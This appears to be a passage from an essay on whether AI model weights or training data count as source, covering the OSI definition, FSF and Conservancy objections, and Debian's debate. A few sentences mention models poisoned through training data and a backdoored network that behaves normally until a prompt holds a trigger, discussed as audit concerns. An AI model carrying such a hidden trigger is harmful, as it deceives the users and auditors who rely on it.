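Suppose the library publishes its fines network, with w = 1, b = −3 and v = 25, and a second library wants to charge 30 cents a day. The second library can change v to 30. If it worked from the receipts instead, it would have to correct three of the five fines and retrain the network, so the weights are the preferred form for this change.

The receipts are better for finding mistakes, because someone with all four can see that the desk charged different amounts for two equally late books. Nobody could spot that overcharge from the clerk's estimated rate of 27 cents a day.

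Large models have the same two kinds of user. Most people who adapt a language model fine-tune its weights on their own examples and don't need the original data. A developer training a model from scratch edits the data and the training code, and may not need the old weights. Some changes, such as removing dangerous knowledge, also last longer when developers make them in the data rather than the weights.

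A ruling about the preferred form is therefore a judgment about what people need in order to change a model. It doesn't settle whether the weights or the training better explain how a network behaves. People fine-tune weights that nobody can read, so a form can be convenient to modify without explaining the network's behavior.

### A description in place of the data

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system includes the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers have to describe all the data, including how they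 obtained, labeled and filtered it, and list where others can download or buy any that is available. They don't have to supply data they can't share.

Karpathy counted the dataset and the architecture as source. The Open Source Initiative adds the training code and the finished weights, and accepts a description in place of some or all of the data. It also disagrees with Karpathy's remark that training systems are becoming a standardized commodity. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that open source software needn't come with a compiler because compilers are standardized, but that developers must include training code because it still varies.

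The same document rejects the idea that training data are source code. People write the Linux kernel, can read it, and can reliably rebuild the binary from it. Language models acquire their behavior in training, often unpredictably, and even their creators find it hard to repeat the process. The difficulty of repeating training is a weak reason to leave data out, because people still need the data to rebuild a model approximately, and the Open Source Initiative doesn't require exact rebuilds of ordinary software either. A better argument is that volunteer groups in the drafting process judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a system.

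The legal reasons are stronger. Hospitals can't publish patients' records, but with a good description of the data, a second hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Laws that permit training on copyrighted works often limit resharing them, and works in the public domain in one country may not be in another. The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data.

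The two documents differ slightly on data that developers are free to share. The definition requires a list of publicly available data and where to get it. The answers to questions include a stricter rule, that open training data "must be shared". A developer who read only the definition might think a list of links was enough.

### Objections from free-software groups

Some critics want the definition of open source AI to treat training data as source code, as Karpathy's analogy does. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who objects that the definition allows secret training data even though "the training data is the source code". Bruce Perens, who is credited with writing the original definition of open source, would keep that original definition and treat the training data as the source. Schneier's *AI Industry is Trying to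 Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) proposes the name "open weights" instead. A separate Open Weight Definition, which FOSS Force reproduces, has ten criteria, none of which requires developers to release data.

The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the General Public License, also wants the training data but doesn't rely on the analogy with source code. Kooyman and Siewicz write in their slides for a 2025 talk, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, that the parts of machine learning systems that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. They start from what users need to control their own computing, which includes being able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further, and conclude that training data should be free.

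The Free Software Foundation had published a preliminary statement to this effect in October 2024, which its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) summarizes. According to FOSS Force, the statement allows that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. The foundation would still call the resulting application nonfree, but using it could be excusable if it did a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The Open Source Initiative also accepts that a hospital may keep its records private, but holds that a model trained on them can still qualify as open source.

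The Free Software Foundation is still working on its criteria. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* reports on an April 2026 post in which the foundation's licensing manager listed what users need, including the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the software's source code. In practice, the foundation applies a narrower test in its own software directory, which evaluates only the software in machine learning applications and not the data or models, according to its *Machine Learning Team* page.

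The Software Freedom Conservancy, another nonprofit, published a more tentative objection in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024). Kühn complains that the definition doesn't require developers to disclose enough for the public to reproduce their development process. Kühn blames this on the Open Source Initiative's decision not to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, and argues that the decision led the drafters to treat the first developers' habits as legitimate. Kühn also thinks the drafters should have consulted the novelists, painters and musicians whose work ends up in training sets.

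Kühn believes that public, freely licensed training sets are the ideal preferred form for modifying these systems, but isn't sure whether anything less is acceptable. Training reduces data to a table of numbers and loses much of it, which Kühn considers philosophically much more complicated than compiling. Kühn expects an answer to take at least a decade and wanted the Open Source Initiative to publish recommendations in the meantime. That seems sensible, although people who distribute software can't always wait that long.

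### Debian's unfinished debate

Debian is a free operating system maintained by volunteers, and its guidelines determine which programs may enter the main section of its archive. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed a rule under which an AI model with a free license but without its original training data or training program would not meet the guidelines. Debian's *General Resolution: Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) records the proposal, which didn't specify whether Debian could put such models in its separate section for nonfree software.

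According to an appendix published by Debian, the drawback is that almost no useful existing model could enter the main section. When the free software movement began, individual developers could write a program like the text editor Emacs and declare it free, but they can't easily train a large model. On the other hand, Debian wouldn't have to copy models of more than 10 gigabytes to thousands of servers.

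*Re: Proposal* (2025), a long message to Debian's mailing list, argues for requiring training data. It accepts that weights are enough for some modifications but doubts that they are enough for all. It also argues that source should let people audit how developers built a program, and weights don't reveal, for instance, their labeling choices. It would require the data even if the original developers had thrown theirs away. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, aims to give everyone the same ability to modify a system as its original developers have.

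The message also warns that a company could tamper with a model by training it to praise the company's products. People with the data might find the cause and, for a smaller model, retrain without it, while people with only the weights would have to reverse engineer the model, which is much harder. That is probably right for ordinary documents, but reading the data doesn't always reveal the cause. The number lists that passed on a preference for cats contained nothing a reader would have noticed.

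The writer is also concerned about consent. The writer thinks that training a classifier on copyrighted photographs of cats is probably fair use, but nobody can redistribute the labeled photographs on free terms unless the photographers agree. Without their agreement, the classifier has no free source, so copyright law might prevent it from being free software even if the law allows the training.

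Opponents also appealed to users' freedom. *A Different Take on AI* (2025), an earlier message to Debian, argues that the model itself is often a preferred form for making derived works, and that too much emphasis on data would help large companies and push out small contributors. Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and Debian developer, expected users to get the excluded models anyway, probably by automatic download. Maintainers would have more work, security would be worse, and people who only wanted to fine-tune a model wouldn't find it in Debian.

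The rule could also have affected old software. *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025) gives the example of gnubg, a backgammon program that has been in Debian since 2001. It plays using neural network weights that have no source under the proposed definition, and for more than 20 years nobody cared. Russ Allbery, a former maintainer of the package, admitted to not having thought much about it.

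Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before a vote. Zhou's main reason, given in *Withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), was that the community was underprepared. Nobody knew how many packages the rule would affect, so Zhou planned to scan the archive for files that might contain models. Zhou also planned to build a small network with a hidden backdoor and ask how people would repair it by editing its matrices, if those were really the preferred form for modification. This is a fair challenge, although most people who think they are would presumably fine-tune the network instead. Even then, they would need to know what to test for, because a fine-tuned model can behave normally until a prompt contains the right cue.

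In February 2026, Thorsten Glaser resubmitted a counter-proposal from the previous year in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*. Glaser argued that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers training a model for analysis but not using a model to produce output, which would need a license or public-domain works.

Debian did vote on AI that August, but the eight proposals in its *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian* (2026) were about whether contributors may use language models in their work. Developers rejected a ban and left the existing licensing rules unchanged, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Debian therefore still has no project-wide ruling on whether a model must come with its training data.

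### Rebuilding a model from its source

Even when the training data is free, rebuilding a model takes computing time and storage. In the message *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025), Pappacoda, a Debian contributor working on software that runs language models, estimates that even fairly trivial models would take dozens of hours on a graphics processor. Pappacoda also notes that storage is a problem, since the original dataset for GPT-2 was 40 gigabytes, while Debian's largest package is 1 gigabyte. But some datasets for small language models are only about 2 gigabytes, and many useful models aren't language models. Pappacoda concludes that Debian can't retrain large language models for now and should distribute models that fit its values.

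A few language models already come with most of what someone would need to rebuild them. When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition in 2024, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licenses. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative doesn't treat these results as certifications. The definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what developers might include, so a model can pass without a full set. Pythia's developers published a full set, and several studies of training history have used it, some as recently as 2025.

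Pythia also provides the best evidence of what a rebuild would produce. The extra runs by van der Wal and colleagues were in effect rebuilds with new seeds, and they mostly had similar average scores but agreed only moderately on individual answers. Such a rebuild would probably satisfy someone who wanted a model of similar ability, but it would not let anyone confirm that the published weights came from the published data, as people can check a program by rebuilding it and comparing the binaries bit by bit.

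That check would also require the seed and the exact order of the data and arithmetic. The Open Source Initiative requires the training code and its settings, which may supply much of this, but it doesn't define how close a "substantially equivalent" system has to be. The second hospital can't produce an exact match because its patients are different people. If its model gives a different diagnosis from the first hospital's, the cause could be the data, the seed or a mistake in the published description.
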